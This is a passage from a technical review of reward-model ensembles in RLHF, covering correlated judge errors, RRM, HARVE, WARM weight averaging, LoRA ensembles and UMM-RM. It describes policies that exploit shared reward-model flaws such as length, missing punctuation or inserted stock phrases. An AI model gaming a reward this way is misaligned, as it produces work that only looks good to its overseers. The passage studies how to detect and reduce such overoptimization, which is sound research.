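| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |

The formula is standard in survey statistics and also gives an effective number of independent members, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same calculation to nine language models judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

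Averaging reward models can still help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging reduces overoptimization. But correlated errors limit how close the average can get to the true reward, as the variance formula shows.

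### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell from the members' scores alone whether an ensemble has a large shared error. Suppose every member gives lists one extra point. Lists may really be one point better, or they may be no better and every member overrates them by one point. Both cases produce the same scores, and therefore the same disagreement, so nothing computed from the scores can distinguish them. The argument works for any feature of a response. Telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

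Disagreement among ensemble members measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. In the example with five members and a correlation of 0.5, that part is 40% of the error variance. The other 60% stays in the mean score, where a policy can exploit it.

Large disagreements between reward models can still be informative. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues measured how the gap between two reward models' scores correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to write text that one model scored high and the other low. The same method found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Adding about 1,000 such responses to the training data as losing examples allowed RLHF to run three times as long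 before overoptimization appeared. But searching for disagreement will miss errors that both models share.

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test of their analysis, in which four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because the test measured errors against another reward model, and according to their analysis, that model's independent mistakes look like errors the four share.

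In a second test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Selecting answers by mean score gave a correct one on 12 problems, compared with 13 for the minimum score and 9 for the best single model. None of the six rules tested differed reliably from the mean. This is weak evidence for preferring the mean, since its result differed from the minimum's by one problem. The test also covered only one task, and the model writing the answers was very weak, with about 3% of its answers correct.

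### Removing known biases directly

If all members of an ensemble learn the same bias from the same data, one remedy is to change the data. *RRM* (2024), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses a shortcut in ordinary reward training. If the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons, a reward model can be 80% accurate by counting words and ignoring the prompt. Length and formatting depend only on the response, but a good answer has to fit its prompt, so *RRM* adds comparisons in which some responses were written for other prompts.

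They add the responses from two other randomly chosen examples to each comparison and label the new pairs by rule. A response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, even if people rejected it in the original comparison, and two responses written for other prompts tie. For example, if the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, a plain recipe beats a long, bulleted answer about tax law, and the tax answer ties with a one-line reply about the weather. Long or bulleted responses now appear among the losers about as often as among the winners, so these features no longer help predict the label.

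The procedure can produce 14 new pairs for every original one, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly inaccurate. This enlarged the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat comparisons, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label responses and trained policies on the resulting pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

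Most of that improvement came from correcting for length. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% in the same test. Without the length correction, the new method raised the result only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The method also handles features other than length. When Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses in the training data, best-of-n picked answers containing the phrase less often with their reward model than with an ordinary one.

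Under the labeling rules, an unsafe response that fits the prompt beats a safe one that does not, and a safe and an unsafe response count as equal if both were written for other prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering such pairs with a separate safety model. The method also cannot be expected to remove biases that depend on the prompt, such as copying from the Reddit post. The new pairs might even strengthen this bias, because a summary of a post nearly always shares more words with that post than a summary of another post does.

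*HARVE* (2026) corrects the reward model after training instead. Its test set has 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with one that exploits a known weakness. The pairs cover 13 patterns, and tests on eight reward models exposed severe failures on particular patterns. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. The method finds the directions in those features that separate exploitative responses from good ones, and removes the part of the weights that lies along them. This requires no retraining, and it made the models more robust than further fine-tuning did while preserving their general accuracy. The method needs example pairs for the patterns it targets, so someone has to notice a bias before it can be corrected.

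## WARM: averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble has to run every member on every response the policy writes. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that scoring a batch of responses with four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters each took 4.04 times as long as with one. Memory use grows in the same way. Larger reward models are also less prone to overoptimization, so a developer with a fixed budget may prefer one big model to five small ones.

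Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed a way to train several reward models but run only one. Their method, whose name stands for weight averaged reward models, merges the members into a single network before the policy's training begins. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the complete lists of parameters of M reward models, the merged model has the parameters

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

A parameter with the value 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another becomes 0.32. The merged network has the same size and speed as each member, but a developer still has to run training M times.

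All members started from the same pretrained language model, which Ramé and colleagues had fine-tuned to write summaries. They also gave every member the same initial scoring layer, fitted while the rest of the network was frozen, so that later training would distort the network's features less. They then trained each member on the same preference data in a different order, with one of three learning rates and one of two dropout rates (the share of units randomly switched off during training).

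### Why the average is a working model

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Suppose two small reward models have two internal units each. In the first model, unit 1 detects accuracy and unit 2 detects padding, and the scoring layer weights them +1 and −1. The second model has the same units in the opposite order, so its scoring weights are −1 and +1. The two models give every summary the same score, but their averaged scoring weights are both 0, so the merged model scores every summary 0.

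Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, because pretraining has already settled which unit does what and fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. It holds if, for every mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂

For the property to hold between two reward models that are right on 75.9% and 76.1% of comparisons, for example, the model with the average of their weights must be right on at least 76.0%. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from identical random weights. WARM therefore cannot merge a pretrain ensemble, the kind that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

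Ramé and colleagues checked the property on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by models other than those that produced the training data. Mixing the parameters of two reward models gave a model that was more accurate than either one, and about as accurate as averaging their scores. This match would be expected if the two sets of parameters are close together, because a network's score is then nearly a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores. The gains were small, with all accuracies in these tests between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

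Merging works only if the reward models are similar, but averaging identical ones gains nothing. Ramé and colleagues added variety by starting some reward models from earlier checkpoints of the summarization fine-tuning, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They named this procedure Baklava after the diamond shape of its diagram, in which the runs fan out from one pretrained model and meet again in the average. The checkpoints require no extra training, but very early ones make poor reward models. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward training run would have taken even less compute, but it gave lower accuracy because the early checkpoints were too weak and the late ones too alike.

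### Features that only some runs learn

Weight averaging is more efficient than score averaging, and Ramé and colleagues argue that it also removes more of what individual runs learn by chance. Their argument uses a simplified reward model with two layers, the first of which extracts features of a response and the second of which turns those features into a score. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p, and a run that has learned the feature both extracts it and uses it in the score.

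Suppose two runs out of ten learn some feature. Averaging the ten scores gives the feature 0.2 of its full strength, because two scores reflect it fully and eight ignore it. Averaging the weights reduces it to 0.04, because the merged first layer extracts the feature at 0.2 of its strength and the merged second layer multiplies the result by another 0.2. In general, if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, its strength is p under score averaging and p² under weight averaging.

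| Share of runs that learn the feature (p) | Weight when scores are averaged | Weight when parameters are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Averaging scores gives a feature that 90% of runs learn 4.5 times the weight of one that 20% learn, while averaging parameters gives it about 20 times the weight. With L layers instead of two, a feature's weight under parameter averaging would be p to the power L. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap, that a run learns a feature completely or not at all, and that training data and runs are unlimited.

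To test for this effect in real reward models, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. A swapped label fits no general pattern, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing details of that example, and different runs should memorize different details. As the theory predicts, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than score averaging did. It was also slightly worse on the correctly labeled training examples but slightly better on summaries from new sources.

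These differences were much smaller than a change from 4.5 to 20 might suggest. In one pair of reward models, accuracy on correctly labeled validation data was about 77%, so a model that had memorized nothing would have agreed with roughly 23% of the swapped labels. The actual agreement was between 45% and 49%, and weight averaging lowered it by only a few points, so most of the memorized noise survived. On summaries from new sources, the two kinds of average differed by less than about one point.

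The formula also implies that WARM does not reduce a bias that every run learns, since 1² is 1, and may even make it stronger relative to other features. If all runs learn to reward length but only half learn to recognize a subtle factual error, length outweighs the error by 2 to 1 under score averaging and by 4 to 1 under weight averaging. This is an inference from the simplified theory, and no experiment in the paper tests it. But Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too.

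### The summarization experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization data, with new labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. PaLM-L reasoned step by step before comparing the summaries in each pair. Ramé and colleagues then trained ten reward models from the much smaller PaLM-XXS and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 test pairs. A WARM model with six members averages the weights of the six most accurate reward models.

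The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 1,000 summaries per post, and PaLM-L judged the selected one. With six models averaged, WARM's choice beat a randomly drawn summary up to 92.5% of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, since with clean labels even single reward models beat it in roughly three quarters of comparisons or more. When PaLM-L compared the methods directly, the alternatives beat WARM about 40% to 50% of the time.

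The advantage was larger in reinforcement learning, where Ramé and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on a six-member WARM model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The WARM policy won 99.8% of comparisons with the starting policy.

WARM delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. The policies were also scored by a larger PaLM reward model that had been pretrained separately. Those scores rose at first and later dropped much lower, whichever reward the policies were trained on. Averaging more reward models delayed the decline. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four added models were the least accurate of the ten. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single model, since the policy could move further from its starting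 point before quality fell.

### How strong the evidence is

The score ensembles in these experiments had only two members because Ramé and colleagues lacked the compute to run more. In a fair comparison, a two-member WARM model did better than a two-member score ensemble. But comparing six merged models with an ensemble of two is weak evidence of how WARM would do against the five-member ensembles of Coste and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues also did not test the conservative rules, such as taking the lowest score.

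A more serious problem is that PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the results, so its judgments could not reveal biases that the reward models had learned from its labels. Such biases could account for some of the 79.4%. The second judge is only a partial check, and no people compared the summaries. Ramé and colleagues rely on earlier work in which this labeling method agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

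Choosing the members by their accuracy on the test pairs may also inflate the merged models' reported accuracy. This matters less for the policy comparisons, because the single reward model was the best of the ten by the same ranking.

Another drawback of merging is that the merged network produces only one score, so a developer can no longer penalize responses on which the members disagree. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a plain mean often did as well as rules that use disagreement.

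### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

Other researchers kept separate scores but had the ensemble members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts three small scoring layers, or heads, on top of a single language model and uses the lowest of their scores as the reward. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, averaged over three seeds. It needed less memory and only one pass through the preference data instead of three. However, the heads all use the same features, so none can penalize a flaw that those features don't capture.

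In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to let the members differ throughout the network. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 66,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five such members together had 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model they shared.

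Ensemble members this small tend to turn out alike, so Zhai and colleagues stacked one of the thin matrices from each member and added a term to the training loss that favors stacks that span many directions. Without this term, disagreement between members rose quickly early in the policy's training and then could not separate good summaries from overoptimized ones. Adding the term made disagreement grow more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

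Even with the more varied ensemble members, a policy trained on their mean score clearly overoptimized on summarization. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation of the scores eliminated the overoptimization across four seeds. The proxy score fell and the gold score rose. This result supports conservative rules more strongly than the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues did, but here too the gold reward model that judged the policy had also labeled the training data. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also keep the policy from good responses, and that the diversity term adds training time.

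### Merging experts inside one network

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026) also averages weights but needs only one main training run. It starts from a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several parallel versions and a router picks a few of them for each token. Fu and Xue made eight copies of each of these layers. One copy is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output, while the router chooses among the other seven. After training the model on preference data, they merged the eight copies into one by a weighted average. The always-active copy kept its 75% weight, and they used 1,000 preference pairs to decide how to divide the remaining 25% among the others.

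The merged reward model ran as fast as an ordinary one and took about twice as long to train, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule. Their gold scores still declined after the peak but stayed well above those of an ordinary reward model.

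GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the resulting answers. Against the mean ensemble, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Fu and Xue did not include WARM in this test. Their WARM model was also weaker than the six-member one of Ramé and colleagues, because it averaged only three members that differed in learning rate. The reward models were also inaccurate. In a separate test on helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary one was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the six-expert one was right 57.6% of the time.

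### Use in released models

Google adopted WARM for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage used improved versions of WARM and two related methods. Its rewards included scores from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, results from running the models' code, and checks of their answers to math problems. The report's description of this stage doesn't include the number of reward models averaged or a test of what WARM contributed.

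Meta also averaged reward models for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or training settings, both for the reward model and for later versions of the language model. It credits earlier work on weight averaging rather than WARM.
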